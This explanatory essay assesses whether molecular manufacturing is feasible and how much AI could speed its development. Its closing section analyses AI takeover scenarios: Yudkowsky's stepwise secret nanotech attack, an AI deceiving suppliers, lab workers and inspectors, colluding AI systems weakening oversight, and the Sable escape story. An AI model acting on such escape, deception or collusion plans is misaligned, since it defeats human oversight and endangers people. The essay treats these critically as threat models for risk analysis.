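Smalley, who died in 2005, held that the assembler was impossible in principle, but none of Open Philanthropy's interviewees did. A single working example would refute a claim of impossibility, and CBN's carbon placements already count against the general version of his argument. Experimenters would have to show many more reactions, on chemically different materials, to answer his doubts about the range of reactions.

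Jones thinks cells prove that sophisticated molecular machines can exist, but doubts that the rigid ones Drexler proposed would work outside a cold vacuum. In 2008 he wrote that if they needed such conditions, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". That seems too strong, because chipmakers already carry out many steps in vacuum chambers to make products that people use in air. His main doubt would be weakened by a small rigid machine with moving parts that ran for months at room temperature, or by a soft machine that built a rigid one.

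Moriarty is partly in this group. In a 2011 interview, he called chemistry driven purely by mechanical force "demonstrably valid" and said Smalley had misunderstood it. But he rejected extending this from a well-chosen material, such as diamond, to virtually any material. Drexler's later proposals use a limited range of materials, so the two may disagree less than it appears. Reliable placement on several unrelated materials would be direct evidence about any remaining disagreement.

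*Possible, but many decades off.* Moriarty also fits in this group. In 2014 he said that, optimistically, microscopes might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, using a method that could not be scaled up. He thought anything more advanced was extremely unlikely before then. Marblestone said that nobody had ruled out self-replication from general feedstock in the long term, but that it was at least decades away. Quick progress on the intermediate steps would be a reason for both to shorten their estimates. CBN's chains of four carbon atoms lie in a single layer, so they don't yet meet Moriarty's description. Building a solid block of a few hundred atoms by 2035 would beat his estimate by about nine years.

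Drexler said in 2014 that, with enough agreement and money, it would be "hard to rule out" achieving molecular manufacturing within ten years of starting a focused programme. Phoenix thought a secret government project might take as little as ten years. Drexler's wording is cautious, and his claim is hard to test because no such programme has begun. The evidence most likely to change his mind would be a well-funded attempt at his preferred route, through proteins and DNA, that stalled for reasons other than money.

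### The survey of 2008

Numerical estimates on the subject are rare. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked people at a conference in Oxford that July to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
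| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The survey had no question about feasibility, but the answers imply a minimum probability. Weapons can't kill a million people unless they exist, so the typical respondent, who gave that outcome a 25 per cent chance, must have thought the weapons at least 25 per cent likely to exist by 2100.

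The 5 per cent figure for extinction from nanotechnology reflects the respondents' views more than the technology's risk, and it is too weak to quote as an expert estimate. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, where Phoenix and a colleague gave a talk on molecular manufacturing. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and did not report how many people answered. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and this could have raised the medians. They also warned that people tend to overestimate dangers that come easily to mind.

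### Dates that came and went

Drexler's original forecast, made in 1986, was ten to fifty years, a range that ends in 2036. Many later forecasts were bolder. In 1999 Yudkowsky reported that Drexler had been estimating roughly 2015, and himself guessed "no later than 2010". The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, said a fabricator within a decade was plausible. Jones quoted and rejected that statement in 2004.

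The Nanofactory Collaboration, the group around Freitas and Merkle, published a four-stage timetable. According to titotal, the group planned to make diamond mechanosynthesis work, then program it to build complex structures, then run it in parallel, all by 2023. Commercial nanofactories were to follow by 2030.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (1999) | Nanotechnology by 2010 | Wrong |
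| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (by 2004) | A fabricator plausible by about 2014 | None built |
| Drexler, as Yudkowsky reported | About 2015 | Wrong |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | First three stages by 2023 | None completed |
| Marblestone (2014) | Serious risks extremely unlikely by 2024 | Right |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | Commercial factories by 2030 | Far behind |
| Drexler (1986) | Assemblers by 2036 at the latest | Open |
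| Moriarty (2014) | Small 3D objects by about 2044, if all goes well | Open |

The National Research Council committee calculated when a different technology, the printing of patterns on chips, might reach atomic scale. If the smallest features kept halving every five years from 90 nanometres, eight halvings would bring them to 0.35 nanometres, about the width of an atom, by the mid-2040s. The committee stressed that nobody could predict the actual course. Printing at that scale would pattern surfaces, and building solid objects would take further advances.

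The missed dates are strong evidence against the forecasters' timing but weaker evidence against feasibility. Suppose you began with even odds that molecular manufacturing is practical, and thought that, if it was, there was a 50 per cent chance of seeing it by 2015. After 2015 passed without it, you should have lowered your odds to 33 per cent. If you had expected it by then only with generous funding that never arrived, you should have lowered them less. Marblestone's success should also count for less, since it is usually easy to be right that a difficult thing won't happen within ten years.

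### Little money and few experts

The US government spent about $1.1 billion a year on nanotechnology research in the mid-2000s and more than $1.5 billion in 2015, but it had no focused programme on molecular manufacturing. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135, only part of which it spent on molecular manufacturing, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had revenue of $2,194. Federal nanotechnology spending in 2015 was more than 1,800 times their combined 2013 revenue.

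Proponents can therefore say that nobody has seriously tried. Jones partly disagrees, arguing that much ordinary research on surfaces and single molecules bears directly on Drexler's designs, and that progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard. He said that Eigler's work moving atoms attracted investment, which fell away when the hoped-for advances didn't follow. The Nottingham group's diamond experiments partly support him, because the group had a project and a willing team but was stopped by problems with the diamond surface itself. Still, Jones said in 2014 that about £10 million a year for ten years would probably be enough for progress in the field. Nobody had spent anything close to that by then, and the sum is small enough that the lack of a proper test looks like a choice.

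Scarce funding also leaves few people qualified to judge. Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that it was hard to find nanoscientists who knew Drexler's work well, and that nobody had formally published a thorough summary of the criticism. Much of the best technical argument was on Jones's blog, including a debate of about 50 pages between Moriarty and Phoenix. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, said that researchers on nanotechnology governance mostly avoided the subject and took the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley as a warning against studying distant technologies.

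Most nanoscientists have not read *Nanosystems*, and most of its careful readers liked the idea enough to finish the book, so a poll of either group deserves less weight than the views of the few people, such as Moriarty, who have both read the theory and done relevant experiments. Since 2025, the scientists with the most practical experience of placing carbon mechanically have worked at CBN, which hopes to sell the technology.

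## How far AI could shorten the work

Research on molecular manufacturing has had little money and few experts. AI could quickly make up for the shortage of experts, because one capable system can run as thousands of copies. The time this would save in developing a nanofactory depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking.

If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains the difficulty with a shopping trip. A shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

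speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. For the shopper, p is two-thirds and s is ten. Even if the travelling took no time, the whole trip would be only three times as fast.

The work needed for a nanofactory consists of designing parts and tools, simulating them, testing them in the laboratory and building the equipment for these tasks. So far, AI has affected each task very differently.

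### Simulating reactions

Since 1926, physicists have had an equation that in principle describes chemical reactions. They can't solve it exactly for anything large because electrons repel one another, so the behaviour of each depends on all the others. An exact calculation has to consider every way of distributing the electrons among the available orbitals (roughly, the places they can occupy). There are about 34 billion ways to distribute 20 electrons among 20 orbitals, and about 2 × 10²² ways to distribute 40 among 40. For comparison, a single germanium atom has 32 electrons.

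Chemists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory, the method behind most of the calculations on the dimer tool, works with the overall density of the electron cloud instead of tracking each electron. It would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one term, which covers the way electrons avoid each other. Nobody does, so chemists choose from many approximate formulas. For small molecules they have more trust in a method called coupled cluster, but its computing time grows much faster with the size of the molecule.

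| Method, in its standard form | Cost with twice as many atoms | Cost with ten times as many atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled cluster | 128 times | 10 million times |
| Density functional theory | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Machine-learned forces | 2 times | 10 times |

The last row describes AI's main contribution. Researchers first use density functional theory to calculate the force on every atom in many different arrangements. A neural network then learns to predict those forces from the positions of neighbouring atoms, without calculating anything about electrons. To simulate a reaction, a computer repeatedly predicts the forces and moves the atoms accordingly, advancing the simulated time by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) at each step.

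In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released a training set of more than 100 million such calculations, on groups of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about six billion processor-hours, or about 60 hours each. A network trained on data like these can run around 10,000 times faster than the method used to produce them.

This could help a lot with the germanium dimer tool. At 10,000 times the speed, its largest simulation would take about ten processor-hours instead of 100,000, and a designer could simulate one placement thousands of times and count the failures. But any error in the original method would carry over to the count. For example, if density functional theory is wrong about which bond breaks, a network that reproduces its results perfectly will make the same mistake in every simulation.

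The networks also add errors of their own. Bowen Deng, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues at Berkeley tested three widely used models and found that all three predicted forces that were too weak when atoms were far from their usual positions, for example at surfaces, around defects or halfway between sites. The models had been trained mostly on arrangements close to stable ones. Mechanosynthesis depends on the arrangements they handled badly, such as a strained tool, a bare surface and a bond about to break. But a small amount of extra training data corrected much of the error, so a team studying one reaction could probably fix its model for that reaction.

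AI may also improve density functional theory, the underlying method. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network on more accurate calculations to supply the theory's missing term, and it predicted the energies of small molecules to within about 0.04 eV. By the equilibrium formula, an error of that size changes a predicted failure rate at room temperature about fivefold, compared with more than 200-fold for the error that Merkle and Freitas expected. The improvement would matter a great deal if it also held for a tool pressed against a crystal, a system with many more atoms and some heavier elements.

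titotal, who runs simulations of this kind for a living, wrote in 2023 that good ones could take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. He expected machine learning to speed up some of them, and thought that a repeat of the dimer project with newer software might have covered silicon as well as diamond, which could have been more useful to experimenters. But he told readers to forget the idea that theory would make experiments unnecessary. The learned models have come further since then than he seems to have expected, although his conclusion still holds for reactions as finely balanced as these.

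Moving parts are much easier to model. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that ordinary molecular simulation can easily handle his proposed machinery. He has a good case for a bearing or an arm, because no bonds form or break while it works, so a computer can treat the atoms as balls joined by springs. AI could therefore produce detailed and fairly reliable designs for machines long before anyone knows whether the reactions needed to build them will work.

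### Designing proteins and machines

Protein design is where AI has saved the most laboratory work. A common test is to design a small protein that sticks to a chosen natural one. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington was screening tens of thousands of designs for each target, and usually fewer than one in a hundred worked. In 2025 Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues in Lausanne reported that between 10 and 100 per cent of the designs from a program called BindCraft worked, depending on the target, with an average of about 46 per cent over twelve targets.

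If each design succeeds independently, a researcher whose designs work 1 per cent of the time has to make about 460 to be 99 per cent sure that at least one works. At 46 per cent, eight are enough. AI has therefore cut both the number of experiments and the design time, at least for this task. Antibodies are harder to design. The American company Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that about 16 per cent of its designed antibodies stuck to their targets, and that for half of its 52 targets, 20 or fewer designs for each target were enough to find one that worked. These are the company's own figures.

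An enzyme has to hold a molecule and carry out a reaction on it. In 2025, Baker's group used a program called RFdiffusion2 to find active enzymes for three kinds of reaction, after testing fewer than 96 designs for each. Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, relying more on physics and pieces of natural proteins than on AI, designed an enzyme that performs a standard test reaction about 30 times a second. That rate is comparable to those of many natural enzymes. It is far below the million operations a second that Drexler wants from mature machines, but a first generation of protein machines would not need to be that fast.

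A molecular machine needs many such parts. If it needed ten, and each design had a 46 per cent chance of working, the chance of all ten working at the first attempt would be about 1 in 2,400. An engineer would instead test each part separately and keep the ones that worked, so a few dozen designs might be enough. But parts that work separately can still fail together, and nobody has published comparable success rates for designing whole machines.

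Drexler concludes that the protein route is open again after 40 years of disappointing progress. He expects design to be the bottleneck in the later stages too, and AI to determine how fast the work goes. The protein results support him on the first stage, but less strongly on the later ones, because the protein programs learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of more than 200,000 structures that experimenters worked out over half a century. The nearest equivalent for mechanical placement is the roughly 740 attempts that CBN counted in its recent preprints, and those attempts cover only a few reactions.

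People have still improved Drexler's machines on paper without any such data. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* reports that his sketch of a manipulator arm would have needed millions of atoms, while a later design that specified every atom needed only 2,596. AI could probably find many more such savings. But nobody has built either arm, and a smaller design is of no use until there is a way to build it.

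### Running microscopes and laboratories

Operating a scanning probe microscope takes a lot of skilled attention. Moriarty, whom titotal quotes, suggested using machine learning to classify images, improve the tip and position atoms. Researchers have done all three on a small scale. In 2018 Mohammad Rashidi and Robert Wolkow at the University of Alberta trained a neural network to recognise a bad tip from its images of hydrogen-covered silicon, so the microscope could keep reshaping the tip until the images improved. In 2022 a group at Aalto University in Finland used a program that learned by trial and error to drag silver atoms across a silver surface. The program then arranged 42 of them in a planned pattern without a person steering.

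People still prepared the surfaces, and cooled and repaired the microscopes. A misplaced silver atom can also be dragged again, so mistakes are easier to correct than in mechanosynthesis, where a misplaced carbon atom has bonded to something.

Automated chemistry laboratories have gone further, with mixed results. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders chosen by software, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Human specialists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, then re-examined the data and argued that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. They thought the software had misread many of the X-ray measurements, and that most of the supposedly new compounds were disordered versions of known ones. An automated version of CBN's experiments would also risk misreading its data, since its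 yields depend on correctly identifying from an image what has bonded to what.

In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more convincing result. OpenAI's model GPT-5 chose the ingredients for about 36,000 small reactions over six rounds in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, and reduced the cost of making a test protein by about 40 per cent. People prepared and loaded the chemicals and monitored the equipment. This work suits robots because it consists of moving measured drops of liquid between standard plates, and a machine can read the outcome from the brightness of each drop, but no standard equipment exists for making germanium tool molecules and spreading them on silicon in a vacuum.

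titotal expected human-paced jobs like sample preparation to limit what AI could do. He added that much of practical research consists of working out why the last experiment failed, and that no AI system could tell that a careless colleague had been contaminating the samples. A system with cameras and good records might now do better at this. It would still need someone, or some robot, to clean the apparatus.

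### The enzyme dispute of September 2026

A recent dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to tell what an AI system has contributed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, claimed that the company's AI system, Claude, had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes belong to viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for one of them sits beside a repeating pattern of DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing.

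Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents, copies of Claude that could plan and carry out their own tasks, worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates. After Anthropic narrowed these to the 20 most promising, one agent found the repeats. The company says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Together the agents worked for about 20,000 hours, which would take a single copy more than two years of continuous work.

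The laboratory work was much less automated. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), an article on a little-known blog, quotes Anthropic as saying that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists". The company has not established what the enzymes do, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, told reporters that the preliminary results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing.

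Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished one. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. It did this by analysing data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its agents found unaided.

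Mestre had also used Claude for the last three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and papers to it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that this raised the question of whether the AI had reached the result independently. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used his drafts to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

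Outsiders can't easily check either side's account. The match between the two findings is only weak evidence of a leak, because two groups that analyse the same data carefully should often notice the same thing. If the drafts did reach the model, the agents may have rediscovered something a person had already given it. Otherwise, they found in a day what very few specialists had noticed since 2022. In both cases, the data came from experiments that other people had done before the search began.

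The second possibility would modestly support the idea that existing data contain discoveries people have missed. Biologists have spent decades filling public databases with DNA sequences, but there is no comparable archive of mechanosynthesis for 950 agents to search.

### Building the equipment

An AI system can design an instrument in an afternoon, but someone has to make it. Anthropic formed its biology group in the spring of 2026, could buy nearly everything it needed, and was announcing early results by September, so a rich company can apparently get an ordinary biology laboratory working within months. Equipment for mechanosynthesis is more specialised. A laboratory that wanted a thousand cryogenic microscopes would first need a supplier able to build that many, and new factories usually take a year or two.

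A lack of computing hardware could also delay the work. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggested that the first superintelligence might not be clever enough to design molecular machines on the chips available at the time. It would then have to wait for people to build much more hardware by ordinary methods, which could take many years. Another commenter pointed out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had shown protein folding to be far easier than anyone expected. That is a good reason not to be confident about how much computing a problem needs before someone has solved it. Designing molecular machines could take more computing than expected, or less.

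### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a superintelligence must sometimes wait for results, but they expect this to matter much less than most people assume. They describe inventing nanotechnology as mostly a cognitive challenge and guess that the testing phase wouldn't have to be very long.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would run at least 10,000 times as fast as a human mind. Waiting a week for a delivery would be like waiting about 190 years, so it would put enormous effort into avoiding the wait. The book suggests that the AI could look for the answer in old observations, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many unreliable tests at once, or combine several tests in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards. Instead of ordering a series of drugs from a laboratory, the AI could order a single bacterium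 with the genes to make all of them. It could also design something that works whichever of its guesses is right. Engineers did this with GPS satellites, which carried one clock program that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not.

Good researchers already do all these things, and an AI that was much better at them would need fewer experiments. One of the page's examples is the Human Genome Project, which did most of its mapping in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment, and finished in 13 years instead of 15. The example is fair, but it also shows that a project full of clever people removing one bottleneck after another saved only two years.

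Yudkowsky made a bolder version of the argument in 2008, in a parable called *That Alien Message*. In a world where Einsteins are common, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries about four million bits, with another batch every ten years. From a few batches, people work out that they are seeing pictures of a universe with five dimensions, and derive its physics. Yudkowsky uses the parable to argue that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still favor Newton's theory.

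The mathematics behind this is sound. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 40 well-chosen bits could in principle pick out one possibility in a trillion. A short video contains millions of bits. But Yudkowsky also states that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with, and that condition is a problem here.

Critics reply that the existing data may not contain the answer. The parable is about discovering a simple law, but chemists already know the law. They lack the outcomes of particular reactions, which they can get only by calculation or experiment. Calculation runs into the limits described above, and for CBN's carbon tool it couldn't determine which bond would break. Other missing facts are specific to a piece of equipment, such as the arrangement of atoms at the end of a tip. That arrangement can't be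 worked out from published papers, because nobody has recorded it.

The best answer to the critics is that an AI needs only enough reactions that it can predict confidently, and can avoid the rest. Engineers do the same when they choose a thick beam over a thin one whose strength they would have to measure. If hundreds of reactions had wide energy gaps, a superintelligence might plan a whole factory from calculations and get most of it right. But if Smalley was right that very few reactions are reliable, it would have to use finely balanced ones and test them.

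The parable relies on experiments more than its moral suggests. Before the people in the story build any nanotechnology, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. They then spend about a century on the equivalent of protein folding, and finally trick an alien into mixing vials that arrive in the post. Their intelligence lets them make very good use of a scientific record that someone else had to create. The argument is therefore persuasive about familiar kinds of chemistry, but much less so about kinds that hardly anyone has tried.

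### The exchange of 2023

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, raised these issues in the comments on titotal's review. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce molecular manufacturing within our lifetimes. He was interested in whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years or less. He thought that if they needed ten years, they would probably have found better ways of taking over the world by then.

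He put the chance that a general-purpose diamondoid factory that can copy itself is possible at all at about 80 per cent, or 95 per cent if it could be made of any material. He considered it obvious that, if such a factory is possible, a galaxy full of superintelligences could build it in a million years. He was still unsure how much less effort would be enough. The work might need clever insights, experiments or computing power, in amounts that nobody could estimate to within many factors of ten.

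Kokotajlo expected insights to come easily to a million superintelligences, but he was torn about whether they would run short of experimental data or computing power first. Overall, he guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance that we will see some very powerful technology resembling a nanofactory, and about a 5 per cent chance that it will be made of diamondoid. He gave diamondoid a much lower chance because he expected the theoretically best material to take far more effort than one that was merely good enough.

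titotal put the chance that a diamondoid factory is possible at all between 0 and 10 per cent. The whole process fails if any one step is unworkable, he argued, and researchers had already found tools that might fuse together or steal hydrogen from one another. With all materials allowed, he was more than 95 per cent sure that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but had no idea how much more impressive.

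Kokotajlo put the chance that diamondoid factories are possible at about 80 per cent, far above titotal's 0–10 per cent. Kokotajlo's 5 per cent is the chance that such factories will actually appear, so it is not comparable with titotal's figure. The two nearly agreed about other materials.

They also disagreed about speed. titotal expected experiments to limit how fast an AI working in secret could go. If it relied on people in a laboratory, it would work at their speed and take more than a few years. If it wanted to do without them, people would first have to build it a specialised automated laboratory, which would also take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he had not assumed secrecy. He thought a million superintelligences with an obedient nation of human helpers might build the automated laboratory in less than a year or in a couple of years, and would need a few years at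 most. Even without that laboratory, he thought, people who only carried out instructions would work much faster than people who had to decide what to do next.

titotal doubted that the million superintelligences would exist or cooperate. Kokotajlo had said they would probably exist by 2030, since anyone who had built one could soon run a million copies, and titotal called this a very wild claim. Kokotajlo then asked whether titotal would still expect failure if the superintelligences did cooperate and had a nation to help them. The thread contains no answer, which is a pity, because the answer would have separated his doubts about chemistry from his doubts about AI.

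Another reader, posting as Muireall, noted that a factory made from something softer than diamondoid would rely more on random motion and would need mechanisms for repair and recycling, as cells do. Such a factory might be no easier to design, and for most products it would struggle to beat the chemical reactors industry already uses. This counts against Kokotajlo's confidence that a good-enough material would be much less work. Ben Snodin, who keeps a list of research on the risks of advanced nanotechnology, thought molecular manufacturing was so hard that it would come relatively late even if AI greatly accelerated progress, though perhaps still soon in calendar years.

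All the percentages are guesses. Kokotajlo said he had made up his 50 per cent and suspected titotal of doing the same, and titotal described his own answers as guesses from someone who is not an experimenter. Both also wrote before CBN published its carbon placements, and those placements ought to make titotal's lowest figures harder to defend.

### Sixty years, thirty or six

titotal had guessed that, at the rate of research in 2023, nanofactories would take at least 60 years, if they were possible at all. Amdahl's law shows what AI would do to that figure under different assumptions.

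| Share of the work that AI accelerates (p) | That share goes 10 times faster | That share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 years | 30 years |
| 90% | 11 years | 6 years |
| 99% | 6.5 years | 7 months |

The 60 years would shrink to 30 if half the work became instant, and to six if nine-tenths did. When AI accelerates a smaller share of the work, making it even faster helps little. If it accelerates half, for example, going from ten times faster to infinitely faster saves only three years. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person would therefore shorten the work almost as much as one that thinks instantly.

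AI would have to eliminate at least 95 per cent of the original time to finish within three years, which is roughly what Kokotajlo had in mind. So the two men could agree about how clever a superintelligence would be and still disagree about whether it could develop nanofactories that quickly, if one thought that a tenth of the work had to happen at human speed and the other thought that only a hundredth did.

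The 60 years is itself a guess about a field in which hardly anyone was working. Much of that time would be spent waiting for someone to pay for research, and more funding could shorten that wait without AI. The formula also treats p as fixed, whereas people reorganise their work when one part becomes much faster. If a year's worth of thinking could be done almost instantly, researchers would do that much to save a day in the laboratory, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to do.

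More accurate simulation would probably increase p the most, because nobody has to test a reaction that a computer can reliably predict. Robots that could prepare samples, change tips and repair microscopes would also increase p, by taking over jobs now limited by human speed. Anthropic's laboratory is already studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement, according to The Insider.

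Running more experiments at once would shorten the part that AI can't accelerate, but only up to a point. Researchers with a thousand microscopes could test a thousand tools in a day. They would still have to find a first step that worked before they could test the second step of an assembly sequence, so a sequence of a hundred steps would take at least a hundred rounds of experiments. That is about three months at one round a day, or more than eight years if each round needed a new tool molecule that took chemists a month to make.

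## Molecular manufacturing in AI threat scenarios

People who worry about molecular manufacturing describe at least four dangers. An AI might develop the technology in secret and attack without warning. An AI or a state might openly build up industry that copies itself quickly, until nobody could resist it. People might misuse a nanofactory. Replicators in the natural environment might multiply out of control. These scenarios require different things, so an argument against one often doesn't apply to the others.

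| Scenario | AI with aims of its own? | Molecular manufacturing? | Secrecy? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret attack | Required | Required | Required until the attack | Slow, visible laboratory work |
| Open growth | Not required, since a state could do it | Not required, but it would be much faster | Not required | Rivals can see it coming |
| Misuse | Not required | Required | Usually required | Someone has to build the first factory |
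| Runaway replicators | Not required | Required | Not required | Energy, heat and a very difficult design |

### Yudkowsky's secret attack

Yudkowsky has described the secret attack since at least 2008. In general terms, it goes like this:

1. A superintelligence works out, mostly by calculation, which proteins would fold into useful machines.
2. It orders the DNA for them from commercial laboratories and gets someone to combine what arrives.
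3. The proteins form a crude machine that follows instructions.
4. That machine builds a better one from tougher material, and after a few generations the result is diamondoid machinery that can copy itself.
5. The machinery spreads unnoticed and acts everywhere at once.

He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and expects a real superintelligence to find something better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to dominate the world completely. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that molecular machinery would give this advantage to whoever had it first, even by only a few months.

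The chain follows the protein route that Drexler proposed in 1981. Its early steps are plausible, since AI programs now routinely design working proteins and commercial laboratories make DNA to order. The fourth step, in which soft machines build hard ones, is the least plausible. No experiment has come close to it, and Jones knew of no clear way to do it.

The chain also has to work after very few attempts. If each round of ordering, delivery and testing took two weeks, a hundred rounds would take nearly four years. A superintelligence might need far fewer rounds, but only if it could predict most of the reactions.

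### Hiding the work

An AI working in secret would have to deceive its suppliers, the people in its laboratory and the owners of the computers it used. It would also face titotal's dilemma, that human laboratories are slow and somebody would first have to build an automated one. titotal concluded that people would have a very good chance of noticing and stopping such a project if they looked for it.

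The history of the field gives some support to both sides. Marblestone thought that even a secret project would leave traces, and CBN's years of unpublished work did leave some, such as patents and government funding. Yet hardly anyone outside CBN noticed the work. An AI might also escape notice by working through a company whose employees believed they were developing an ordinary product, so that the work was visible but its purpose was hidden.

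Secrecy also conflicts with speed. The market for cryogenic microscopes is so small that an order for a thousand would attract attention. A project small enough to go unnoticed would probably have to run its experiments a few at a time.

Kokotajlo replied that the work need not be covert, because a whole nation might help. Governments and companies would have good reasons to do so, since a nanofactory would be enormously valuable. The AI would then have to conceal only its intentions.

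That answers titotal's point about slow laboratories better than his point about detection. People who knew about the project could inspect the designs, insist on controls, or start a competing project with a different AI. The AI would have to deceive them about what its machines could do, perhaps for years, while other AI systems helped check its work. If people already trusted those systems, and the systems were colluding with the first, the inspections would offer little protection. The argument then depends on whether people can tell what an AI wants rather than on chemistry, and molecular manufacturing doesn't affect whether they can.

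### The version in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a different scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. In Part II, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and computers, and uses people who don't know they are working for it. It then causes a pandemic, and the survivors turn to AI and robots to replace the workers they have lost.

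Sable takes over without molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that they deliberately gave Sable no general ability to build things with atomic precision during the takeover. They expect a real superintelligence to develop something at least as powerful, but say that this guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book".

In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, molecular machines appear in chapter 9, after the AI Sable has won. The book's *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* lists the chapter's speculative technologies, including artificial ribosomes, tiny molecular machines, computers the size of stars, and oceans that boil as they carry away waste heat. Yudkowsky and Soares chose these as their best guess at what physics allows. They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical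 limits than that it would use these particular inventions. In the book's *Resources for Part II*, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and warn against fixating on one story. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* retells the scenario with several details changed.

The book's version is harder to dismiss than the older chain because it doesn't rely on soft machines building hard ones. However, Sable depends on people for much longer, since they have to build its robots and keep its computers running, and they might find out what it is doing at any point in those years. Whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity is one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, according to a critique in Lawfare.

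If molecular manufacturing turned out to be impossible, estimates of the danger from AI should fall, though the change may be small. Some readers think the estimates should hardly change, because molecular manufacturing was only ever an example of how an AI might win. Others reply that Yudkowsky presumably picked a good example. Its importance to the case for AI risk depends mostly on how plausible the alternatives are. If an AI had three independent routes to power, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 87.5 per cent, and removing one route would lower it to 75 per cent. If the other two routes had only a 5 per cent chance each, the same loss would lower the AI's chances from about 55 per cent to about 10 per cent.

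Several writers think AI threat scenarios are plausible without molecular manufacturing. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no more intelligent than humans could defeat humanity by force of numbers. He estimated that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That many capable copies, thinking together and recruiting human allies, would be a threat without any new chemistry, but they would still need people or machines to do the physical work.

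### Power, chips and repairs

An AI that killed or disabled everyone would need another way to supply its computers with electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips, all of which people now provide. Electricity would run out first. Grid operators continuously balance supply and demand, and without them and the crews who clear faults, most grids would probably fail within hours or days.

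Chips would last longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a processor, about 9 per cent would be lost each year, and half would be gone after about seven years. Many of the faults were probably repairable, so a well-maintained stock might last longer still.

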